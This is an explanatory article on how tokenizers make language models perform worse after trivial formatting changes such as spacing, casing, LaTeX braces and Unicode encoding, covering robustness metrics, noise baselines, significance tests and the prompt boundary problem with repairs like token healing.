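# Trivial Formatting Differences That Cause Large Performance Drops in Language Models on Code, Mathematics and Markup

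## What counts as a trivial formatting difference, and how text becomes tokens

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a run of symbols, and a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into these units. Two texts that mean the same to a person can therefore become different token sequences, and the model sometimes answers one worse than the other. The difference can be as small as a space, a capital letter or a pair of braces.

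A writer can type the unit "cubic metres" as `m^3`, or in the typesetting language LaTeX as `$m^3$`, `$m^{3}$` or `$m^{ 3 }$`. The three LaTeX versions print the same symbol, and a reader takes all four to mean the same thing. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers, and they list how several of these tokenizers split the four spellings into tokens. The table shows the results for two of these tokenizers, taken from the multilingual models BLOOM and mBERT, and omits any space that belongs to a token.

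| Spelling | BLOOM | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| `m^3` | `m` `^3` | `m` `^` `3` |
| `$m^3$` | `$m` `^3` `$` | `$` `m` `^` `3` `$` |
| `$m^{3}$` | `$m` `^{3` `}$` | `$` `m` `^` `{` `3` `}` `$` |
| `$m^{ 3 }$` | `$m` `^{` `3` `}$` | `$` `m` `^` `{` `3` `}` `$` |

The two spaces in the last row split BLOOM's `^{3` token in two. They don't change mBERT's tokens, because its tokenizer splits at every punctuation mark and discards spaces. Models' answers to questions also differ across the four spellings.

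### The limits of "trivial"

A surface change is an edit to spacing, casing, punctuation, line breaks or character encoding that leaves the meaning of the text or program unchanged. Whether an edit qualifies depends on the language and where in the text it occurs.

In Java, `a+b` and `a + b` mean the same thing. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) uses this fact in eighteen rewriting rules that each insert a space between two neighbouring pieces of code, at least one of them an operator or a bracket. LaTeX also ignores most spaces in math mode, so `$a+b$` and `$a + b$` print alike. Some spaces do matter in both languages. A space inside Java's `++` breaks the operator, and the space in `\cdot m` marks the end of the command name, so removing it to give `\cdotm` causes an error.

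In code, spacing and case often carry meaning. Indentation in Python determines whether a line belongs to a loop. A space inside a quoted string is part of the program's data. `total` and `Total` are different names in Java and Python.

Renaming is a borderline case. Six further TOKDRIFT rules convert identifiers from one casing style to another, for example from `maxDepth` to `max_depth` or `MAX_DEPTH`. The program behaves as before if every use of the name changes and nothing outside the file refers to the old one. But programmers also use casing to convey information. In both languages, capitals with underscores mark a constant, so changing `maxDepth` to `MAX_DEPTH` suggests that the value is fixed. Replacing the name with `v1` removes much more information, because a human or a model may have used the word "depth" to work out what the code does. A worse answer after a renaming may therefore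 come mostly from the lost hint rather than from the new tokens.

Small formatting changes can also alter meaning in ordinary prose. One TokSuite question asks what "Apple" is in the sentence "I work at Apple", and lowercasing the "A" would weaken the clue that it is a company. The number 1.028 is a little over one in English but over a thousand in Italian. Replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one is harmless to someone reading a sentence, but in a program it creates a new identifier. TokSuite also contains misspellings and dialect forms, such as "weak" for "week", which fall outside the definition because they change the words themselves.

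### From text to tokens

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) defines tokenization as a mapping from a sequence of symbols to a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, each of which can then be assigned a vector of real numbers. Byte-level models such as ByT5, which has 259 vocabulary entries and no learned tokenizer, use single bytes as tokens. This makes sequences much longer, which requires more computation. Most models use larger units, with vocabularies of about 32,000 to more than 250,000 entries.

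The process usually starts with pre-tokenization. Fixed rules, written as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), split the text into pieces, and no token may cross a split. Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, call the pieces pretokens and explain the pattern behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. The pattern offers several alternatives, in this order:

1. a run of letters, with at most one space or punctuation mark in front, which ends where a small letter meets a capital;
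2. one to three digits;
3. a run of symbols, with an optional space in front and any line breaks that follow;
4. white space that ends in a line break;
5. a run of white space, short of its last character if other text follows;
6. any white space still left over.

*Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* (2026) explains, for three generations of OpenAI patterns, that earlier alternatives take priority over later ones. The GPT-4o design is still in use. The technical report for a recent model, *Motif 3* (2026), prints a nearly identical pattern and calls it conventional. According to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), developers used earlier patterns without much empirical justification.

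The pattern splits `$m^{3}$` into four pretokens: `$m` `^{` `3` `}$`. The first alternative attaches the dollar sign to the letter, and the closing brace and second dollar sign form one run of symbols. Adding spaces around the 3, as in `$m^{ 3 }$`, gives five pretokens (with `␣` marking a space): `$m` `^{` `␣` `3` `␣}$`. A space can lead a word or a run of symbols but not a number, so the space before the 3 stands alone, while the space after it joins the closing symbols and changes `}$` to `␣}$`.

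Most tokenizers then apply byte-pair encoding (BPE) within each pretoken. BPE began as a compression method, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. The paper's sample program uses a toy dictionary in which `low` occurs 5 times, `lower` 2 times, `newest` 6 times and `widest` 3 times. Each word starts as separate letters plus an end-of-word mark, written `·` here. The algorithm counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. If pairs tie, the program merges the one that occurred first.

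| Merge | New symbol | Count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `e` + `s` → `es` | 9 | 6 in `newest`, 3 in `widest` |
| 2 | `es` + `t` → `est` | 9 | the same words |
| 3 | `est` + `·` → `est·` | 9 | the same words |
| 4 | `l` + `o` → `lo` | 7 | 5 in `low`, 2 in `lower` |
| 5 | `lo` + `w` → `low` | 7 | the same words |

The pair `w` + `e` began with a count of 8, which is more than `l` + `o` ever had. It was not chosen because six of its occurrences were in `newest`, where the first merge had already used the `e`. BPE is greedy in that early merges determine which later ones remain possible.

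To cut a new text, the tokenizer replays the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word `lowest` is not in the dictionary, but it comes out as `low` `est·`. With a capital letter the result changes. No merge starts from `L`, so `Lowest` becomes `L` `o` `w` `est·`, four tokens where there were two. (This assumes that the starting alphabet includes capitals. Modern tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes, so they can spell anything.)

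A tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so it produces one particular sequence for each string, called the canonical tokenization, although many other sequences from the same vocabulary would spell the same string. Common words tend to become single tokens, and Schmidt and colleagues cite a finding that 75–90% of pretokens do so after training. A surface change changes the tokens most when it turns a common pretoken into a rare one.

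Some tokenizers use methods other than BPE. WordPiece, used by mBERT, chooses the merges that most raise the likelihood of the training text. Unigram, used by the multilingual model XGLM, starts with a large set of candidate pieces and drops the ones whose removal lowers that likelihood least.

In the last step, each vocabulary entry's ID number selects one row of a table of vectors, the embedding table. This lookup doesn't use spelling, so even entries that differ only in capitalization have separate rows, and the model has to learn from its training text that they are related. Many vocabularies contain such near-duplicates. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma-2 has several entries for "hello", and that many modern tokenizers keep separate tokens for the word with and without a leading space.

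### What a compiler does instead

A compiler also begins by cutting its input into tokens. The component that does this, the lexer, follows the grammar of the programming language. As Li and colleagues explain, a lexer turns `x+1` into an identifier, an operator and a literal, and it turns `x + 1` into the same three tokens. White space can separate tokens but otherwise disappears. (Python's lexer is a partial exception, since it converts changes of indentation into tokens of their own.)

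A language model's tokenizer does not follow this grammar. In one TOKDRIFT example, it splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, joining the full stop to the name and cutting the name at an arbitrary point. Adding a space after the full stop changes the tokens to `.` and `␣factorial`, which happens to match a lexer's boundaries. There are still two tokens, but both are different. In another example, the brackets, colon and line break after a Python function name form a single token, and adding a space before the colon splits it. Most spacing rules of this kind increase the number of tokens.

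Meister uses three TokEval metrics to measure the mismatch between tokens and the syntax of code. The first parses code in fifteen programming languages and counts how often the smallest grammatical units begin and end exactly at token boundaries. The second gives the share of identifiers split into more than one token. The third checks whether an operator has its own token or shares one with its operand, as in `+3`.

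### Design choices that differ between tokenizers

Runs of spaces matter most in code, where nested lines begin with them. Altıntaş and colleagues classify GPT-2's tokenizer as one that makes each white-space character a separate token, so deep indentation becomes a long sequence. The tokenizers of Llama-3.2, GPT-4o and Qwen-3 keep a run together during pre-tokenization, and the learning algorithm then learns tokens for the common lengths. Developers can also add tokens for set lengths by hand. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) reports that the model's developers replaced the last 23 regular entries of the vocabulary with runs of 2 to 24 spaces. Such tokens can reduce the number needed for code by 30%, according to a figure quoted in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

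The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM replace tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces with a single space. Many spacing changes therefore don't affect the tokens, but the original text can't be recovered from the tokens either. A Python program loses its indentation, which makes these tokenizers unsuited to code.

Some recent tokenizers let a token span several words. In *Motif 3*, a second training stage allows a pretoken to continue across a single space into the next word. Two spaces would then end the pretoken, so an accidental extra space that used to add one white-space token can break up a whole phrase.

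Tokenizers differ even more in how they split numbers. Those of Salamandra, Qwen-3 and Gemma-2 split every number into single digits, so "2025" becomes `2` `0` `2` `5`. GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 group digits from the left in chunks of up to three, so "1337" becomes `133` `7`. BLOOM has no special rule for numbers, so its tokenizer's learning algorithm determines the splits, and it produced a token like `^{3`.

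Grouping digits from the left ignores place value, because thousands boundaries fall every three digits from the right. Meister scores tokenizers by how well their cuts match these boundaries. The GPT-4o pattern splits 1234567 into `123` `456` `7`, whereas the thousands boundaries would give `1` `234` `567`. Writing the number as 1,234,567 improves the alignment, because the commas force cuts at those boundaries.

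Letter case affects both stages. GPT-4o's pattern splits a name such as `sortedList` before the capital, while GPT-2's pattern doesn't distinguish uppercase from lowercase, so any split there comes from BPE. Because BPE merges are learned mainly from lowercase text, uppercase words tend to break into more tokens. In one TOKDRIFT rewrite, for example, `␣triangle` `_area` becomes `␣TRI` `ANGLE` `_AREA`. TokenMonster, a tokenizer in the TokSuite collection, avoids much of this by converting words to lowercase, so "Google" yields the token `google`.

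Zero-width characters are invisible and often enter a text through copying and pasting. Most of the TokSuite tokenizers give them tokens, ByT5 encodes each one as three bytes, and mBERT and XGLM normalise or remove them. Removing them is not always safe, because Persian spelling uses a zero-width character to control how letters join.

### Unicode normalisation

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows more than one encoding of what looks like the same text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two relations. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, and covers characters that share a core identity but may look different, such as ¼ and 1/4. Unicode normalisation rewrites equivalent text into one standard encoding. Three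 of its forms matter for tokenizers:

- NFC composes characters where it can. The letter C followed by a separate cedilla becomes the single character Ç.
- NFD takes them apart. The single character Ç becomes C followed by a cedilla.
- NFKC first replaces compatibility characters with their plain counterparts and then composes. The superscript in m² becomes an ordinary digit, giving m2.

NFKC is lossy because it turns both m² and m2 into m2, so a reader can't tell from the result which one the writer typed. This can change the meaning in mathematics, where x² is a square and x2 may be the name of a second variable. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text and notes that mathematical notation uses some compatibility characters to express differences of meaning. Its FAQ recommends NFKC only for loose matching.

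Tokenizers also differ in the normalisation they apply. Qwen-3 and Salamandra use NFC, TokenMonster uses NFD and XGLM uses NFKC. GPT-2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 use none, so their vocabularies can contain two tokens that both look like é. NFKC converts full-width, circled, script and superscript letters to ordinary ones, but it doesn't remove underlining or strike-through or correct upside-down text. It also leaves Cyrillic а unchanged, because that is a separate letter rather than a variant of Latin a. None of the forms changes plain ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and keyboard symbols), so normalisation cannot remove the differences between the spellings of `m^3` or between two ways of spacing a line of Java.

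### Surface changes and their effect on tokens

The effects below follow from a pattern like GPT-4o's, except where the table lists another tokenizer. `⏎` stands for a line break and `⇥` for a tab.

| Surface change | Example | Effect on the tokens | Where it is not trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space beside a symbol | `(String` → `( String` | The bracket separates from the word, which takes its form with a leading space | Inside quoted strings and operators such as `++` |
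| Second space between words | `a b` → `a  b` | `␣b` stays as it was and a white-space token appears before it | Quoted strings, text in columns |
| Tab in place of spaces | Four spaces before `return` → one tab | The pretokens `␣␣␣` `␣return` become `⇥return` | Python code that mixes the two, tab-separated data |
| Space at the end of a line | `:⏎` → `:␣⏎` | One pretoken becomes `:` and `␣⏎` | Markdown, where two such spaces force a line break |
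| Case | `triangle_area` → `TRIANGLE_AREA` | Whole words break into rarer pieces | Identifiers, unless every use changes; proper names |
| Punctuation in numbers | `1234567` → `1,234,567` | The digit groups move and the commas become tokens | Code, where a comma separates values |
| LaTeX delimiters | `$m$` → `\(m\)` | `$m` `$` becomes `\(` `m` `\)` | Software that recognises only one of the two |
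| LaTeX braces | `$m^3$` → `$m^{3}$` | `^` becomes `^{`, and the closing brace joins the next symbol | Exponents of several digits: `m^10` raises only the 1 |
| Look-alike letter | Latin a → Cyrillic а | Merges that built the word no longer apply, and it falls into pieces | Identifiers, web addresses |
| Styled letters | Python → Ｐｙｔｈｏｎ | Six bytes become eighteen, in rare tokens or single bytes; NFKC restores the plain word | Mathematical alphabets, where ℍ and H differ |
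| Accent encoding | é as one character → e plus accent | Two bytes become three; NFC or NFD removes the difference | Software that compares raw bytes, such as some file systems |
| Zero-width character | An invisible space inside a word | The word splits at that point; mBERT and XGLM normalise or remove the character | Persian and other scripts that use such characters in spelling |

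## How a performance drop is measured

A change in the tokens doesn't always lead to a worse answer, so researchers run a model on a set of test items, make a surface change to the items, run the model again and compare the scores. They report the comparison in five main ways, and the same results can look harmless in one and alarming in another.

### The five metrics

In the formulas below, N is the number of items, and A and A′ are the model's accuracy before and after the formatting change. L is the number of items lost (answered correctly only before the change), and G is the number gained (answered correctly only after it).

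The simplest metric is the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

A′ − A = (G − L) / N

Li and colleagues point out that gains and losses cancel, so a model that starts getting thirty items wrong and thirty others right shows no change. They also note that N includes items that the rewriting rule leaves unchanged, which dilutes the effect.

The relative drop divides the loss by the accuracy before it:

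(A − A′) / A

Altıntaş and colleagues use the relative drop to compare models that start from different scores. A loss of five points is a relative drop of about 6% for a model that starts at 80%, but 25% for one that starts at 20%. On multiple-choice tests, guessing usually limits how large the relative drop can be. With four options, guessing scores about 25%. A model that falls from 80% to that level has a relative drop of 69%, while one that starts at 40% can't show a relative drop of more than about 38% unless it does worse than chance.

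The flip rate counts movement in both directions:

(L + G) / M

M is the number of items whose text the change altered. Li and colleagues call this metric "sensitivity". Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, count a flip whenever the answer changes, even from one wrong option to another. Their flip rates can therefore be higher than Li and colleagues' sensitivity for the same outputs.

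The robust pass rate comes from *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that write code. For each problem the researchers create s altered variants, usually five, and count the problem as solved only if the model solves every variant:

R = (problems solved in all s variants) / N

The robust drop, (A − R) / A, compares this with ordinary accuracy. If the model makes n attempts at each variant, the general formula is the average over all problems of

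1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and r is the number of attempts that succeed on all s variants at once. The result is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts include at least one such success.

Ordinary accuracy and the robust pass rate can rank models in opposite orders. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, tested two models with 7 billion parameters on ReCode's version of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The model with a tokenizer solved 32.9% of the original problems and the byte-level model 26.2%. Their robust pass rates over five variants, averaged over four families of changes, were 14.9% and 18.7%. (Those families include rewritten code and reworded descriptions as well as surface changes.)

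The last metric, spread, treats no format as the original. It is the gap between the best and the worst of several formats:

max(A₁, …, Aₙ) − min(A₁, …, Aₙ)

Trying more formats can only widen the measured gap between the best and worst ones. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks, so they describe their spreads as lower bounds. Their best-known figure, 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, was the largest spread they found, and the median across their models and settings was 7.5 points.

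### One result, several headlines

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems. With all 100 prompts reformatted, it fails 6 of the problems it had solved and solves 4 others, for a total of 48.

| Metric | Calculation | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 48% − 50% | −2 points | Formatting hardly matters |
| Relative drop | (50 − 48) / 50 | 4% | Formatting costs the model 4% of its accuracy |
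| Flip rate | (6 + 4) / 100 | 10% | One result in ten depends on formatting |
| Robust pass rate over both forms | (50 − 6) / 100 | 44% | Model reliably solves only 44% of problems |
| Robust drop over both forms | (50 − 44) / 50 | 12% | Nearly one success in eight is fragile |

The last two rows count the original as one of the variants. ReCode counts only the altered ones, so with a single variant its robust pass rate would be 48% and its robust drop 4%. The spread between the two formats is 2 points. If the rule had altered only 40 prompts, including all ten that flipped, the flip rate would be 25% and the change in accuracy would still be 2 points.

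### Drops that appear without a formatting effect

Models often choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Under a worst-case metric, this randomness looks like a performance drop. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time however the problem is formatted, the chance that five runs all succeed is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The robust drop, from 0.9 to 0.59, is then 34%, although formatting had no effect.

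ReCode's combined scores are even stricter. To pass in the category for docstrings (the descriptions inside functions), a model has to solve five variants for each of ten kinds of change. A model that succeeds in 90% of runs would solve all fifty about one time in 200. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Even so, the drops they measured grew with the number of variants, so robust pass rates based on different numbers of variants are not comparable.

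Randomness inflates the flip rate too. If the chance of success is p on every run, two runs on the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9. Randomness also inflates the spread. If ten equally good formats with a true accuracy of 50% were each tested on a separate random sample of 100 questions, the best would score about 15 points above the worst on average by chance alone. Using the same questions for every format reduces this gap but doesn't always remove it.

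The choice of questions can also create a drop. Researchers sometimes keep only the questions that a model answers correctly in their original form, since accuracy can't fall on a question it already gets wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 questions. It answers about 70 correctly, and the researchers keep those. On a second run with nothing changed, it answers about 49 of the 70 correctly. Accuracy on these questions falls from 100% to 70% because the model got some of them right by luck the first time.

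Selection of this kind has misled researchers in image recognition. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on a second version of the ImageNet test set. The team that built it had tried to match the quality of the images using human judgements, but these were noisy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured again and corrected for the resulting bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

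Greedy decoding doesn't fully solve the selection problem. If researchers keep a wording because models did well on it, models will tend to do worse on other wordings, even if each wording always produces the same answer. This matters for TokSuite because Altıntaş and colleagues chose its questions for high accuracy in their original form. A fairer baseline would come from a fresh run or, where decoding is deterministic, from other harmless rewordings of the same questions.

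Small test sets cause a different problem, because their results are imprecise in both directions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error of accuracy is

√(A(1 − A) / N)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 80% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems, that is about 6 points each way. TokSuite has 40 general questions in each language, plus 20 on arithmetic and 44 on science and technology. At 75% accuracy, the margin is about 13 points for 40 questions and 19 for 20.

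Adding many variants of each question improves precision less than adding the same number of new questions, because if a question is easy for a model, the model will probably answer most of its variants correctly. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this dependence. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

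### Separating the effect from the noise

The most direct remedy is to run the unchanged input several times and measure how much the results vary. If two runs on identical prompts disagree on 9% of items, a flip rate of 10% after reformatting is weak evidence of a formatting effect. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's results can differ between two tests by more than the published gap between two models. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 20 times on the original code and 20 times on altered versions. Even with that many runs, only swings of about 25 points or more can be distinguished from noise on any single task.

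Yang and colleagues argue for a second kind of baseline, a harmless edit of a different type. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase test, the model would have seemed specifically sensitive to gender. In their main tests, they also matched the share of tokens that the two edits changed, because larger edits probably cause more answers to change.

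Repeated runs show whether reformatting changes performance more than chance does, and a matched paraphrase shows whether it changes performance more than other small edits do. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) suggests that reformatting often may not have a larger effect than other small edits. The study found that different types of harmless change acted largely as interchangeable noise, and that replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect.

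Miller advises against using greedy decoding, or otherwise lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness), just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make the results less precise. Under greedy decoding, a model with a 51% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always get it right, and one with a 49% chance will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the variance of scores between questions. Miller prefers to average several runs per question, though this takes more compute. In a similar example, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Greedy decoding is still reasonable for studying how a model behaves under it.

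Paired tests compare the model's results on the same items in both formats. McNemar's test counts only the items whose result changed and checks whether they split between losses and gains more unevenly than coin tosses would. In the worked example, the split is 6 losses to 4 gains. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 75% of the time, so the result is no evidence of a drop. With ten changed results, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 would pass the usual 5% threshold. The same percentages on 1,000 problems would give 60 losses and 40 gains, which just misses the threshold.

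McNemar's test checks only whether losses and gains differ in number. A model that lost 200 items and gained 200 would show no significant drop, however unstable it was. Only a noise baseline could show whether 400 flips was unusual.

When items have graded scores, such as the share of ten runs that succeeded, researchers can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences by size and checks whether the losses outweigh the gains. Altıntaş and colleagues use it to compare tokenizers.

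Pairing also narrows the error bars. In the worked example, the 2-point drop has a margin of error of about 6 points if the analysis pairs the items, and about 14 points if it treats the two runs as separate samples.

Testing many changes at once produces false positives. TOKDRIFT applies 24 rules to nine models, which makes at least 216 comparisons. If no rule had any effect, about eleven comparisons would still pass a 5% significance threshold. To limit these false positives, *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, adds a Holm correction to its McNemar tests. The correction requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

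For metrics without a convenient formula, such as the difference between two flip rates, researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw N items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate the metric, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Each draw must keep a question together with all its variants, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases. Drawing variants separately would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. The same study sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as equivalent. This helps support a claim that formatting has no effect, because a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small.

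### What a report should state

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge a reported drop:

- The exact strings before and after the change, including invisible characters. According to *perturber* (2026), researchers tend to write their own code for each kind of change, and small differences between versions make their results hard to compare. Readers can also use the strings to check that the meaning survived. When five people compared samples of ReCode's original and altered prompts, a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of pairs.
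- The exact model version, since a newer release may have a different tokenizer as well as different training.
- The decoding settings, including the temperature and the number of runs per item.
- The number of items, how the researchers chose them, how many the change altered, and how many answers the grading program couldn't read. In one condition of *A, B, C, or Stable?*, 29 of 1,140 answers had no score. Accuracy was 83.0% with those counted as wrong and 85.1% with them left out, a gap as large as the drop in the worked example.
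- The metric and the raw counts behind it. From N, M, L, G and the number solved before the change, a reader can calculate the change in accuracy, the relative drop and the flip rate.
- The noise baseline, measured with the same metric and the same number of runs, with a confidence interval for the difference.

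## How token boundaries alone can change an answer

A formatting change alters both the characters of a prompt and the tokens that encode them. If a model then gives a worse answer, either could be the cause. The change in tokens could lower performance in four ways, each with its own testable consequences.

| Explanation | How it would work | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | A familiar word breaks into pieces that mean little by themselves | Damage grows with the number of extra tokens |
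| Rare sequences | Each token may be common, but the model seldom or never met them in this order | Damage depends on how often the sequence occurred in training, not on its length; training on varied tokenizations should reduce it |
| Digit grouping | Digits of different place value end up in one token | Only work with numbers suffers, errors cluster at group boundaries, and any separator that realigns the groups helps |
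| Lost information | Normalisation turns two different texts into the same tokens | The model can't tell the two texts apart, and a larger model does no better |

The alternative explanation is that the character pattern itself is rare. Few programmers write `x [ 0 ]` in Python, so training data contains little code spaced like that, however it is tokenized. If this explanation is right, a byte-level model should also perform worse on such code, and changing the tokens while keeping the characters should do little harm. Both causes can also operate together.

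Researchers can isolate the effect of token boundaries by keeping the text the same and moving only the boundaries. They have done this at the end of the prompt, throughout the prompt and inside numbers, with very different results.

### The prompt boundary problem

A tokenizer processes the prompt separately from the text that will follow it, so a token always ends where the prompt ends. Sometimes the tokenizer would have joined the prompt's last characters to the ones that follow. The model then starts from a token sequence that almost never appeared in its training data. Researchers call this the prompt boundary problem, the partial token problem or tokenization bias.

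A toy vocabulary of six tokens shows how it works: `=`, `␣`, `5`, `7`, `␣5` and `␣7`, where `␣` is a space. The tokenizer joins a space to the digit after it whenever it can. Suppose the training text has 100 lines:

| Text | Lines | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `=␣5` | 80 | `=` `␣5` |
| `=␣7` | 10 | `=` `␣7` |
| `=␣␣5` | 5 | `=` `␣` `␣5` |
| `=5` | 5 | `=` `5` |

A user now types `=␣`, ending with a space. Of the 95 lines that begin this way, 80 continue with a 5, so the next character should be a 5 with 84% probability. But the tokenizer splits the prompt into the tokens `=` and `␣`. A separate space token occurs only in the five lines with a double space, where the token `␣5` always follows it. A model that has learned the training text perfectly will therefore add a second space and give an immediate 5 a probability of zero.

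The model still has the information needed for the right answer. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, prove that a token-level model and the matching byte-level model give every complete text the same probability. They can disagree only about how to continue an unfinished one. To get the correct probability of a prompt s, one adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that cover it:

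P(s) = Σ P(t), over all t in cover(s)

A token sequence t covers s if the tokenizer could produce it, its text begins with s, and only its last token reaches the end of s or runs past it. The probability that the next character is c is then

P(c | s) = P(sc) / P(s)

where sc is the prompt with c added. In the toy example, three sequences cover `=␣`. They are `=` `␣5`, `=` `␣7` and `=` `␣`, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05, for a total of 0.95. Only `=` `␣5` covers `=␣5`. (The sequence `=` `␣` `5` spells the same text, but the tokenizer never produces it.) The result is 0.80 / 0.95, or 84%, as it should be.

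Real models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can come close. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the small model OLMo2-1B the prompt "Hello wor", and it assigned "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. Given only "Hello", it assigned the token "␣world" a probability of 0.03, sixty times as much. The model was therefore less likely to produce the intended text when the prompt already contained part of "world".

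In English, users can avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no space after it. Code has no equally simple rule, because tokenizers merge neighbouring punctuation marks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, took 200 snippets in each of six programming languages and counted how often the end of a punctuation mark falls inside a token. This happened 50% to 68% of the time for six of the seven tokenizers they examined, and 16% to 33% of the time for Gemma's. For example, a programmer who pauses after the brackets in `def main():` may have stopped inside the single token `():`.

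Xu and colleagues measured the damage by giving models a very easy task. Each prompt contained a short Python program from the MBPP benchmark, an instruction to repeat it, and the beginning of the repetition. In one version, the repetition stopped after a punctuation mark in the middle of a token. In the other, it stopped slightly earlier, at the last token boundary. The table shows how often the models continued correctly.

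| Model | Test cases | Stops at a token boundary | Stops inside a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5,223 | 88.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,863 | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 5,863 | 99.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,325 | 99.6% | 4.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4,729 | 99.8% | 5.0% |

For four of the models, the probability of the correct next token fell about a thousandfold or more. For Gemma, it fell only about tenfold, but accuracy dropped just as much. Typical errors were adding an extra space, as in the toy example, and skipping a character. Xu and colleagues chose prompts that end inside a token, so these figures measure how severe the problem is when it occurs, not how often.

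Unfamiliar token sequences, rather than fragmented words, cause these failures. In the `main()` example, the brackets and the colon are common tokens and no word is split, but the model lacks training on the colon as a separate token after the brackets. Within a model family, larger models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned their tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly, and so assign less probability to sequences it never produces.

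The problem mainly affects code completion and other uses in which the model continues a text directly. In chat applications, special tokens separate the user's message from the answer, so no ordinary token can cross that boundary. Tokenizers with tokens that span several words could make the problem common in English too.

### Repairs and their measured gains

The simplest repair is token healing, which Lundberg and Ribeiro proposed in 2023. It removes the prompt's last token and makes the model generate a token that begins with the removed text. In the toy example, it removes `␣` and leaves `=`. The model can then choose only among `␣5`, `␣7` and `␣`, and their relative probabilities are exactly correct.

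The software company JetBrains built token healing into its code editors. *Full Line Code Completion* (2024) describes the company's completion models, which have only 100 million parameters but use very long tokens, such as `for i in range (`. A programmer who stops typing after `for i` has stopped inside that token. Long tokens make it easier to suggest whole lines, but they also make such stops more frequent.

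Token healing backs up the prompt by one token, which is sometimes not enough. In an example from *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), GPT-2 receives the prompt "Hello, worl". Token healing removes only the final "l" and leaves an unusual token boundary before it, and the model writes "worlwide". Phan and colleagues found similar failures in code. When a prompt stopped after `odd_colla` in a program about the Collatz conjecture, the model with token healing wrote `odd_collapse` instead of `odd_collatz`.

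Token alignment backs up further, removing three tokens by default and restricting the model's choices until it has reproduced all the removed text. Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion*, using a benchmark of programming problems whose prompts include part of a correct solution. The table gives the share of Python problems that StarCoder, a 2023 code model, solved on the first attempt. In the last column, the prompt is cut back to a point that avoids the token-boundary problem, and the model runs without token alignment.

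| Where the prompt ends | No repair | Token alignment | Prompt cut back, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word | 30% | 57% | 53% |
| Inside a run of punctuation | 45% | 59% | 58% |
| After a space between words | 54% | 56% | 57% |
| After the indentation of a line | 17% | 43% | 49% |
| Inside a run of white space | 32% | 44% | 49% |

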